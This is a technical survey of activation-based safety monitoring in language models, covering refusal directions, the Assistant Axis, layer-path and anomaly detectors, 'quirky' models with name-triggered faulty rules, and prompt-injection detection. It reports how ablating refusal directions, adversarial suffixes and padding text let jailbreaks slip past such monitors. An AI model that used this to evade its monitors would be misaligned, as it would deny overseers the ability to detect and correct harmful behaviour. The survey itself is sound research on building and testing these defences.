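Arditi and colleagues could add or remove most refusals with one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal more likely, and that removing it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They searched for these directions by gradient descent on a loss that encoded both requirements, instead of subtracting mean activations.

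The regions they found, called concept cones, have the form

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

without the zero vector, where the $b_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A cone is smaller than a subspace because the weights can't be negative. With two basis vectors, it covers the quarter of the plane between them. The plane also contains $-b_1$, which would reduce refusal when added.

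Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how often removing one jailbroke the model. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, but the weakest sampled directions became much less effective at this as the number of dimensions increased. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

Perpendicular directions in a cone can still affect each other. When the researchers removed one direction, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore searched for directions that leave each other's strength unchanged at every layer, and found several, each less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these directions together produced more jailbreaks than removing the original refusal direction.

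An attacker can influence at least one of these directions through the prompt. Adversarial suffixes optimised to suppress it jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A detector that monitors only the original refusal direction might miss such an attack. But Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target answers and refusals by manipulating that original direction, and they note that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

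The number of dimensions also depends on which refusals one includes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the safety direction nearly stopped safety refusals, but models still refused about 30–50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. A single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals broadly.

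*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead counts the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance, and finds that refusals of harmless requests require substantially more than refusals of harmful ones. This count includes variation in topic and wording, so it probably overstates how many dimensions refusal itself needs.

One direction is enough to cause refusals, and several different ones can prevent them. These experiments change refusal rather than predict harm, so they don't determine how many directions a detector should use. A second direction is worth adding to a detector if it catches more harmful prompts from new sources at the same false-positive rate.

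### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. It automatically produces two groups of activations, one with the trait and one largely without it, and subtracts one mean from the other, the same calculation that gives the simplest harm direction. Chen and colleagues used movement along these vectors to detect changes in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning.

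Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to 275 roles, including editors, jesters and ghosts. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play each role while answering 240 questions under five system prompts. Another model checked which responses expressed the role. They then averaged the middle-layer activations over the tokens of those responses to get a vector for each role.

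PCA on these vectors produced a similar first component in all three models. It ranged from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant and evaluator, which were close to each model's default Assistant character. Here the direction of largest variance did match the concept, because the researchers had built the data to vary in character. On ordinary chat responses, all the persona components together explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations.

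The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the role vectors. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend using this difference instead of the first component, because the first component might represent something else in another model.

Movement along the axis was studied in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the user. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Users tended to cause this drift when they disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to describe its inner experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, but it may not hold with real people.

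Drift along the axis is only partly gradual. The content of the latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the next response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous response. In one conversation, Qwen's activations moved far from the Assistant end after a jailbreak prompt cast it as an information broker who facilitates insider trading. Ordinary requests for explanations later brought the activations back, and Qwen then refused half the time when asked about obtaining a fake passport.

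Position on the axis also partly predicted harmful answers. Lu and colleagues began conversations with 2,750 combinations of role and question, then asked harmful questions in the next turn. Distance from the Assistant end correlated with the rate of harmful answers (r = 0.39 to 0.52, or 15–27% of the variance). Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, and the demon role produced more harmful answers. So an alarm based on distance along the axis would also flag a lot of harmless role-play.

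Lu and colleagues used the axis to change behaviour too. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum projection $\tau$ along the axis $v$ and raises any activation that falls below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the formula adds $1.5v$. An activation with a projection of 3 stays the same. Capping activations in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks. This is good evidence that the axis affects the models' behaviour, though none of the three models studied was a frontier or reasoning model.

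The score for drift along the Assistant Axis is a projection onto one chosen direction, so changes orthogonal to that direction don't affect it. This means it doesn't measure general abnormality. An assistant that calmly follows a planted instruction to forward someone's mail might stay at the Assistant end throughout, yet its activation could be far from a fitted distribution of normal activations. Detecting that requires a different measurement.

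### The path through the layers

Most of the detectors described so far read one layer, or treat several layers as an unordered collection. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, also use the order of the layers. At each layer $l$, they fit a regularised Fisher direction $v_l$ to harmful and harmless prompts, then compute the cosine between $v_l$ and the activation at the prompt's last token. The sequence of cosines from first layer to last is the prompt's path.

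In Llama 3.1 8B, paths for harmful prompts stayed near zero for about eight layers, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more. Paths for harmless prompts stayed flat or moved up and down around zero.

Their detector, HERALD, summarises each path with seven numbers and feeds them to a small neural network. The numbers include the final value, the average, the total rise, the share of steps that go up and the first layer where the path passes a threshold (the onset). Consider two prompts in a model with five layers:

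| Path | Final value | Average | Steps that rise | Onset (threshold 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.05, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 4 of 4 | Layer 3 |
| 0, 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 3 of 4 | Layer 2 |

A detector that reads only the last layer can't distinguish these two, but HERALD can.

The researchers fitted a separate direction at each layer to give harmful prompts higher scores, so a rising path may just mean that harmful and harmless prompts become easier to separate in later layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt's formal argument assumes that this separation grows with depth.

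They suggest that the method suits jailbreaks because jailbreaks reveal their intent gradually. But a prompt that reveals its intent gradually across tokens need not do so across layers, because at the last token even the first layer can attend to the whole prompt. Their own results also fit this explanation poorly. In Llama, jailbreaks became visible earlier than direct harmful requests, with an average onset at layer 7 compared with layer 14. The early layers may be picking up typical jailbreak wording.

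On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, HERALD reached an F1 score of 98.4 using activations from OLMo2 7B. The training prompts came from WildGuardMix, which shares a source with WildJailbreak. Mohammad and Bayazıt therefore also tested 412 WildJailbreak prompts with little wording in common with the training data and attack strategies absent from it:

| Detector | WildJailbreak F1 | F1 on the 412 less familiar prompts |
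|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2 7B | 98.4 | 95.7 |
| HERALD on Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 | 93.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 96.9 | 94.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt's results show HERALD beating every safety classifier on WildJailbreak only for OLMo2, although they write that it did so with all four models it monitored. On the less familiar prompts, the OLMo2 version led Llama Guard 3 by just 0.9 points. It was 4 points behind Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat and 8 points behind on OpenAI's moderation benchmark.

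An F1 score doesn't show how a detector would perform at a strict false-positive rate. HERALD flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, depending on the model. In the earlier example of a million requests, that would mean about 29,000 to 61,000 false alarms. An attacker can also weaken the signal by adding harmless text. Appending 200 harmless tokens to jailbreaks lowered HERALD's WildGuardMix F1 from 86.3 to 81.5 on Llama.

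### Does the path add to the best layer?

Mohammad and Bayazıt compared HERALD with simpler detectors that use the same layer directions. These are the F1 scores on OLMo2 7B:

| What the detector reads | Average over benchmarks | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| Best single layer | 88.5 | 96.5 |
| All layers, as raw values | 88.4 | 97.1 |
| All layers, in order, with a recurrent network | 88.9 | 97.8 |
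| Seven path features (HERALD) | 89.3 | 98.4 |

HERALD beats the best single layer by 0.8 points on average and by 1.9 on WildJailbreak. (An appendix gives an average gain of 1.8, but it compares an average over seven benchmarks with one over eight. On the same seven, the gain is 1.0.) A small network given the raw values from all layers did no better on average than the best single layer, so more readings alone don't explain HERALD's advantage. This is some evidence that the shape of the path matters, although the differences are small.

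A more direct test would shuffle the layers into the same new order for every prompt, recompute the path features and retrain the classifier. Shuffling preserves every reading but destroys the shape of the path. If performance stayed the same, it would come from the collection of readings HERALD uses, not from how they change from layer to layer.

HERALD should also be compared with a stronger single-layer detector. The current one uses only one projection, whereas a probe trained on the full activation could use everything in that layer. HERALD and the probe should use the same training data, with the probe's layer chosen on separate validation prompts. If HERALD then caught more jailbreaks of kinds absent from training at a 1% false-positive rate, that would be good evidence that the path through the layers adds useful information.

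## Activation baselines and distance from normal

Evidence is mixed on whether distance from a baseline of normal activations is a useful warning sign. Anomaly scores detect some kinds of altered behaviour well and others barely at all. The strongest result on harmful prompts was probably due largely to punctuation.

### What a baseline consists of

A baseline consists of reference inputs, an extraction protocol and a fitted summary of the resulting activations. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) introduced a detector called LatentBiopsy, whose reference inputs were 200 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The extraction protocol was to record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of each prompt. The fitted summary was a single direction, plus the mean and standard deviation of the angles between that direction and the 200 activations.

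Changing any of the three parts changes what counts as abnormal. A prompt that looks strange next to 200 short instructions may look ordinary next to 200 legal contracts. The reference inputs also have to be trustworthy, because an attack that is common among them becomes part of the baseline.

Baselines usually come from the monitored model itself, but *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gets its baseline from a second model trained to match the monitored model's activations.

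### Four ways to measure distance

The simplest score is a z-score along a chosen direction $w$. If the baseline's projections onto $w$ have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a new activation $x$ scores

$$z = \frac{w \cdot x - m}{s}$$

A z-score of 3 means the projection is three standard deviations above the baseline average. Like any projection, this score misses changes perpendicular to $w$.

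The second score is the angle between the activation and a unit reference direction $c$, which is often the baseline's mean direction or its top principal component:

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot c}{\|x\|}\right)$$

LatentBiopsy uses the top principal component. It then measures how many standard deviations the angle $\theta$ lies from the baseline's average, and treats unusually small and unusually large angles as equally suspicious.

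Mahalanobis distance uses all directions at once and measures each in units of the baseline's own spread:

$$d = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline mean and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. Suppose the mean is $(10, 0)$, and the baseline has a standard deviation of 5 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second, with no correlation between them. The point $(18, 0)$ is 8 away from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is only $8/5 = 1.6$. The point $(10, 2)$ is 2 away, and its Mahalanobis distance is $2/0.5 = 4$. The first point is four times as far from the mean in ordinary distance, even though baseline points often lie 8 from the mean along the first coordinate and almost never lie 2 from it along the second.

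The full covariance matrix also accounts for coordinates that move together. If two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But $(1, -1)$ has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.5, compared with 1.0 for $(1, 1)$, because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together.

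Mahalanobis distance equals the largest z-score that the activation has along any direction. Unlike angles, it stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, as long as the baseline changes too. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *How is BERT surprised?* that if the baseline follows a normal distribution, ranking activations by this distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are.

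A single mean and covariance fit badly when the baseline has several clusters. If half the reference inputs are short questions and half are stories, the average may lie in the empty space between them, and an activation there would score zero. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing an activation only with its nearest neighbours in the baseline:

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{\text{average density around the neighbours of } x}{\text{density around } x}$$

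The density around a point is roughly one divided by its average distance to its nearest baseline points, though the full definition also limits the effect of very small distances. Suppose neighbouring questions are 0.1 apart and neighbouring stories are 2 apart. A new activation at a distance of 1 from the nearest questions has a factor of about 10, because its surroundings are ten times as sparse as theirs. A new activation at a distance of 2 from the nearest stories has a factor of about 1, which is normal.

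### How a large shift can disappear

The typical Mahalanobis distance of a normal activation grows with the number of dimensions, because each independent direction adds 1 on average to the squared distance. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance averages 4,096, so the typical distance is about 64. A distance of 4 would be unusually large in two dimensions but far too small for a normal activation in this residual stream.

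An attack that shifts activations by four standard deviations along one direction adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the baseline is normally distributed, the squared distance already varies by about 90 from one harmless input to the next, so it barely detects the attack, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A labelled probe that measured the right direction would have an AUROC of 0.998 on the same activations. The shift would need to be about 15 standard deviations for Mahalanobis distance to reach an AUROC of 0.95.

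This is a general reason anomaly scores can fail on activations that a probe separates easily. Using fewer dimensions helps a lot. In 32 dimensions, the same four-standard-deviation shift gives an AUROC of nearly 0.9 if the shifted direction is among the 32. But choosing which dimensions to keep requires guessing what the attack will change.

### What distorts the scores

Llorente-Saguer notes that activations in the standard transformer design get longer with depth. If their typical length is 10 at layer 2 and 200 at layer 20, turning an activation by 5° moves it by 0.87 at layer 2 and 17.4 at layer 20. A detector that added up ordinary distances over all layers would mostly measure the last few layers.

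Angles avoid the problem by ignoring length, but length may contain useful information. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead standardises each layer's score against baseline scores from the same layer before combining layers.

Within a layer, a few coordinates often have much larger values than the rest, and these can dominate measures of distance. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and 999 others have a standard deviation of 1, the first accounts for about 91% of the average squared distance from the mean. Large coordinates can also distort angles. If one coordinate is close to 300 in every activation and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two otherwise unrelated activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Subtracting the baseline mean before computing angles removes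 this shared offset.

Dividing by the spread prevents large coordinates from dominating, but it also amplifies coordinates that hardly vary, which can help or hurt detection. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that misbehaviour shows up most clearly in coordinates that hardly vary on clean inputs. Llorente-Saguer got the best results from the ten dimensions that varied most. But that test scored prompts by their angles to the two largest principal components, so it had little chance of detecting a signal in other dimensions.

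### Too few reference inputs

Mahalanobis distance needs far more reference inputs than the 200 used in LatentBiopsy. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, 200 activations can vary around their mean along at most 199 directions. The estimated variance along the other 825 directions is zero, so almost any new activation, harmless or not, would be infinitely far from the mean by this measure.

Having more inputs than dimensions doesn't fully solve the problem. With 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 normally distributed reference activations, the average squared distance of those activations from their own mean is about 1,000. For new activations from the same source, the average is about 2,000, because the fitted covariance partly fits random variation in the reference sample. A threshold set on the reference inputs would therefore flag nearly every new input, so the threshold has to be set on separate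 harmless inputs.

Researchers reduce this error in several ways. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* scales each coordinate separately within a layer, which leaves only one variance per coordinate to estimate but ignores correlations. In the correlated example above, it would give $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ the same score. *TrajGuard* (2026) keeps only some principal components and then applies shrinkage, which moves the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. (It also fits a second distribution to malicious examples, so it isn't a pure anomaly detector.)

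The amount of data needed depends on the summary. Li and colleagues fitted a full covariance matrix to 768-dimensional activations, and accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 sentences, or around 15,000 vectors at an average of 15 tokens per sentence. LatentBiopsy estimates only one direction and two numbers, and its results were close to their final level with 100 prompts.

### Harmless inputs that look unusual

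Li and colleagues studied which kinds of odd text produce unusual activations in three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They fitted a normal distribution to each layer's activations on sentences from a large collection of British English, then scored how unusual each token's activations were in new sentences. In the lower layers, rare words scored as far more unusual than common ones. This effect weakened in higher layers, but in two of the models it never quite disappeared.

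In RoBERTa, grammatical errors such as "the boy eat the sandwich" raised the scores above those of normal sentences at earlier layers than errors of meaning such as "the house eats the sandwich" did. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as "the customer served the waitress", did not raise the scores at any layer.

An instruction planted in a document resembles the last kind, because it can be fluent text that doesn't belong there. If current models behave similarly, such an instruction may not produce an unusual distance, while a harmless question containing rare technical terms might. But these were small models from several years ago, so the result may not carry over.

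Prompt length can also change a score. Suppose each coordinate is normally distributed and varies independently between tokens. Its maximum is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in a 10-token prompt and 2.5 in a 100-token prompt. Max-pooling would therefore make every coordinate about one standard deviation higher for the longer prompt, regardless of content. Summing token scores has a similar effect. Li and colleagues used sums, but they compared sentences of nearly equal length.

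A change of language or topic is harder to correct for. If the developer adds Icelandic poems and tax questions to the baseline, harmless inputs of those kinds will score lower, but so will attacks that resemble them. Using a separate baseline for each language or topic limits this problem, though each baseline needs enough reference inputs.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Distance from a baseline may be better suited to detecting changes in how a model reaches its answers than to recognising harmful topics. Paul Christiano proposed this use, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. A supervisor collects cases in which the model's answers are known to be trustworthy and fits a baseline to the model's activations on those cases. If the model later answers for a different reason, its activations may be unusual, even if nobody can check the answer or knows what caused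 the change.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the task of judging film or product reviews, it should check only whether the text contains any word from a list of positive words. The researchers trained eight language models separately on each of 12 such tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

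Their detector represented each question by a short vector instead of its full activations. To build the vector, they trained a linear probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers on easy questions and combined the probes' outputs across layers. They fitted a mean and covariance to the vectors for Alice's easy questions and scored new questions by Mahalanobis distance. The probes needed labels for right and wrong answers, but the detector had no examples of Bob.

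The test was to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both groups were harder than the baseline, so flagging difficult questions would not have worked. With the best kinds of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over 11 tasks. It was almost perfect on most arithmetic tasks and about 0.8 on tasks where the model had hardly learned to treat the two names differently. Using one number per layer may have helped, since it avoids most of the problems with high-dimensional distances.

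A weakness of this early result is that every baseline question contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed just by checking whether "Alice" was missing.

### The 2025 comparison

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 "Alice-like" names that called for correct answers and 16 names that called for the faulty rule. The baseline contained only four of the Alice-like names, with questions from the easiest quarter of each task. The test used 12 other names of each kind, with questions from the hardest quarter. A name's absence from the baseline therefore did not indicate that the faulty rule applied.

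This change made detection with Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and the drop was large on many tasks. The earlier scores therefore partly reflected the names.

Johnston and colleagues then compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average AUROC across all detectors for each task, followed by the AUROC of the best detector. The best values are biased upward because they come from choosing a detector and layer after seeing the test results.

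| Task | Mistral average | Mistral best | Llama average | Llama best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| City hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector worked across all tasks and both models. Some failures are uninformative because Llama had not learned to treat the names differently on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also severely imbalanced, with over 99% of correct answers "true" in the baseline and over 99% "false" in the test. But Llama had learned the difference on sentiment, and the average detector was still close to chance there.

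The choice of distance mattered less than the task. Averaged over tasks, the local outlier factor on activations had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for Mahalanobis distance. Across tasks and layers, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.97. Results from counting SAE features that were never active on the baseline had a correlation of 0.99 with those from Mahalanobis distance. All of these detectors tended to work when Alice's and Bob's activations were far apart relative to their spread, and none did well when the two groups were very close.

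Johnston and colleagues also tried scores that relate more closely to the model's mechanism. They estimated how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head, then looked for unusual patterns in these effects. This method did slightly worse overall than using activations, though it sometimes did modestly better than chance when activations did not. Simply combining the two kinds of information didn't help.

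Mahalanobis distance did about as well on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer as on the rest (0.83 and 0.79 for Mistral), so the successful detectors weren't responding specifically to wrong answers. They may have detected that the model was following a different rule, which is the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection, or only that the model had put the name in a different group.

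Detection improved when the researchers also gave the detector the unlabelled test questions, many of which were Bob's. One such method finds directions along which the test data vary more than the trusted data. It averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This could help a developer who reviews stored conversations, but a system that has to catch the first anomaly can't use it.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may work as weak detectors where mistakes do little harm, but aren't ready for high-stakes use. The tasks were simple and the faulty rules artificial, so the averages are a poor guide to performance on other kinds of misbehaviour.

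### LatentBiopsy's result

LatentBiopsy seemed to show that distance could detect harmful requests too. In the March 2026 paper, Llorente-Saguer tested the method on base, chat and abliterated versions of two small Qwen models. With a baseline of only 200 harmless Alpaca instructions, it distinguished AdvBench requests from other Alpaca instructions with an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964. In all six models, it perfectly separated AdvBench requests from the alarming but safe questions in XSTest.

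The false-alarm rate was fairly high despite these AUROCs. The paper's precision figures imply that catching 90% of the harmful prompts meant flagging about 7–13% of the harmless ones. In the base version of Qwen3.5, the angles averaged 67° for harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 16°, and 104° for harmful prompts, so a typical harmful prompt was about 2.4 standard deviations from normal. If the harmless angles followed the fitted normal distribution, a 1% false-positive rate would require a threshold of 2.6 standard deviations, and most of the harmful prompts would fall just short of it.

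The angles of the harmful prompts also had a standard deviation of only about 2°, which is suspiciously small given that AdvBench covers subjects from hacking to violence. Llorente-Saguer suggested that the prompts might share a narrow sentence template, which could give them nearly identical activations at the last token. Llorente-Saguer named this as the paper's main empirical limitation and called for a test on more varied prompts.

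Harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones in Qwen3.5 but smaller angles in Qwen2.5. The two-sided score can handle both cases, but it doesn't explain why harmful prompts would shift the angle in opposite directions in the two models.

### The full stop at the end

The punctuation difference between AdvBench and Alpaca, described earlier, offers a much simpler explanation. In a second paper, which fitted the labelled harm directions, Llorente-Saguer found a final punctuation mark on 100% of AdvBench prompts, 0.1% of Alpaca instructions and none of the XSTest questions. That mark alone separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99.

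LatentBiopsy is especially vulnerable to this because it reads the last token. If the prompts were entered without a chat template, as the paper's description suggests, the last token was a full stop in nearly every harmful prompt and a word in nearly every harmless one. That would explain why the harmful angles were so similar and why the separation from XSTest was perfect. It would also explain why abliteration made no difference, since removing a model's ability to refuse shouldn't affect how it processes a full stop.

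With the punctuation removed, the methods that used no harmful examples had AUROCs below 0.78 and caught under 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The angle from the baseline mean caught at most 1.2%, while flagging prompts at random would catch about 1%. On two models, a randomly chosen direction caught 7–8%, more than any of these methods.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of punctuation, because the second study replaced last-token extraction with max-pooling, used 100 reference prompts instead of 200, and added harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. It also measured the angle from the baseline mean instead of from the top principal component.

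The last change can explain only a little of the drop. The first paper also tested the angle from the mean, as a comparison method, so its AUROC is available for both studies:

| Model | First study | Second study, punctuation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 base | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5 chat | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 abliterated | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 chat | 0.95 | 0.66 |
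| Qwen2.5 abliterated | 0.94 | 0.68 |

The two studies used different abliterated versions of Qwen3.5, and the second included XSTest among the harmless prompts. LatentBiopsy did well with 100 prompts, so the size of the baseline is unlikely to matter much.

The new harmful prompts can't plausibly account for the whole drop either. AdvBench supplied 370 of the 670 harmful prompts in the second test. If those had still reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the base version of Qwen2.5, the other 300 would have needed an AUROC of about 0.18 to bring the average down to 0.61, which means they would have had to look far more normal than the harmless prompts.

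This leaves punctuation and pooling as the main candidates, which are hard to separate. Max-pooling uses every token, so it would probably have weakened the effect of a final full stop even if Llorente-Saguer had left the punctuation in. The obvious test is to rerun LatentBiopsy with only the punctuation removed. At the reported speed of about 20 milliseconds per prompt, this would take around half a minute for the smaller model on the author's laptop. Until someone reports that result, punctuation is the most likely but unproven explanation for most of LatentBiopsy's success.

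The second study's results also depend on the choice of harmless prompts. For the chat version of Qwen3.5, the angle from the mean separated harmful prompts from XSTest questions with an AUROC of 0.957. The overall AUROC was only 0.758, so testing on XSTest alone would have overstated the detector's performance. The AUROC against Alpaca must have been about 0.66.

Directions fitted to labelled examples still worked well on the same activations, so the harmful prompts differed consistently from the harmless ones, but not in a way that made them unusual overall.

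### What distance alone can identify

A large distance shows that an input is unusual relative to one baseline under one extraction protocol, but not whether the cause is an attack, a rare word or a full stop. A small distance is weak evidence of safety, since a plainly worded harmful request can look like an ordinary instruction.

The share of harmful prompts that a distance score can detect depends on how much their activations overlap with those of harmless prompts. *Trust The Typical* (2026) analyses this for detectors fitted only to safe text. Suppose 30% of harmful prompts have activations outside the region where harmless ones occur, and the other 70% are distributed exactly like harmless ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, no score based on these activations could catch more than 30.7% of the harmful prompts. A better formula or a larger baseline wouldn't raise this limit, but activations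 from another layer might overlap less.

Recent results suggest the overlap may be smaller in larger models. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested detectors fitted only to safe data on six chat models. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.76 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.84 to 0.91 on five models with at least 8 billion parameters. Llorente-Saguer's main tests used only models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so small model size may partly explain the poor results. Johnston and colleagues instead found worse detection on the more capable of their two models, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

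Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid the problems of high-dimensional distance. One of their methods converts activations to SAE codes, divides the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the most frequently active features. It then measures the distance from a new input to the centre of the nearest cluster. This method scored 0.76 to 0.94, better than Mahalanobis distance on five of the six models, usually by a small margin. A linear probe trained on labelled examples scored 0.97 to 0.99.

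Distance can still be useful alongside a detector trained on known harms, since the two may miss different cases. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined a safety classifier with Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how improbable the text was. On average, the combination caught 7 percentage points more of the misaligned cases than the classifier alone. Mahalanobis distance helped most on the datasets whose activations differed most clearly from familiar ones.

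A few labels can also make distance much more informative. Chen and colleagues found that unsafe inputs fell mostly into a small number of the safe clusters, so the same distance was a stronger sign of an unsafe input in some clusters than in others. When they adjusted the scores using unsafe examples equal to about 1% of the data, performance became nearly optimal. This makes the method practical for harms that someone already has examples of, but it gives up the main advantage of an anomaly score, which is that it needs no such examples.

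## Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that a model reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a software tool. A jailbreak is wording meant to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Probes can usually detect when an agent (a model that acts by calling tools) has just read an injection. There is much less evidence that probes respond to malicious content specifically, or that they detect when the agent obeys the injection. Jailbreak detectors can do well on familiar prompts, but their false-positive rates vary a lot between collections of harmless prompts.

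A jailbreak usually contains a harmful request from the user, with extra wording around it. In a prompt injection, the user's request is normally innocent, and the planted instruction can look innocent too. Forwarding an email, for example, is harmless if the user asked for it. A harm direction may therefore have nothing to detect, because the instruction's source makes it an attack.

### The user's task as the baseline

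One way to look for an injection is to compare the model's activation before and after it reads outside text:

$$\delta = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

The user's task is then the reference. $\delta$ should mostly reflect the information in the text if the text only supplies information, but it may also contain a shift towards a new task if the text gives the model one. Abdelnabi and colleagues developed an early method of this kind in *Get My Drift?* (2025). *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as detecting injected tasks by tracking how activations shift when a model processes outside text.

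A detector can use these differences with or without labelled attacks. It can be a probe trained on labelled differences from clean and injected text, or a baseline fitted to clean differences that gives new ones an anomaly score.

Unlike a global baseline, subtracting the earlier activation removes much of the variation between users' tasks. Suppose that, along some direction, the user's task makes activations vary with a standard deviation of 3, and harmless outside text adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. An injection shifts the activation by 2. Against a global baseline, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{9 + 1} = 3.16$, so the shift is only 0.63 standard deviations. If everything is normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.67 and the detector catches about 5% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Subtracting the earlier activation leaves a standard deviation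 of 1, so the same shift is 2 standard deviations. The AUROC rises to 0.92 and the detector catches 37% of injections at the same false-positive rate.

This assumes that the task contributes exactly the same amount before and after. More generally, if its contribution has variance $\sigma^2$ at both points and the two contributions have correlation $\rho$, the variance left after subtraction is

$$2(1 - \rho)\sigma^2$$

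This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ is above 0.5, so below that, subtraction increases the noise. Taking both activations at the same kind of token, such as the template marker just before a reply, probably keeps the correlation high. A very long document might lower it.

Pairing doesn't remove variation in the outside text, so a web page in Icelandic may still produce an unusual difference when most baseline pages are in English. Pairing also subtracts whatever the user asked for, including a plainly harmful request, so it is a poor way to detect misuse.

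Comparing activations from before and after the model reads a text suits agents, because they alternate between acting and reading. The model has already computed an activation before each tool result arrives, so the comparison takes almost no extra compute. But Dong and colleagues note that most earlier work on injection signals covers single-turn chats or injections in the user's own prompt. The newer agent studies use only the activation after reading for their main results, so those results don't show how much the comparison would help.

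### Reading an injection and obeying it

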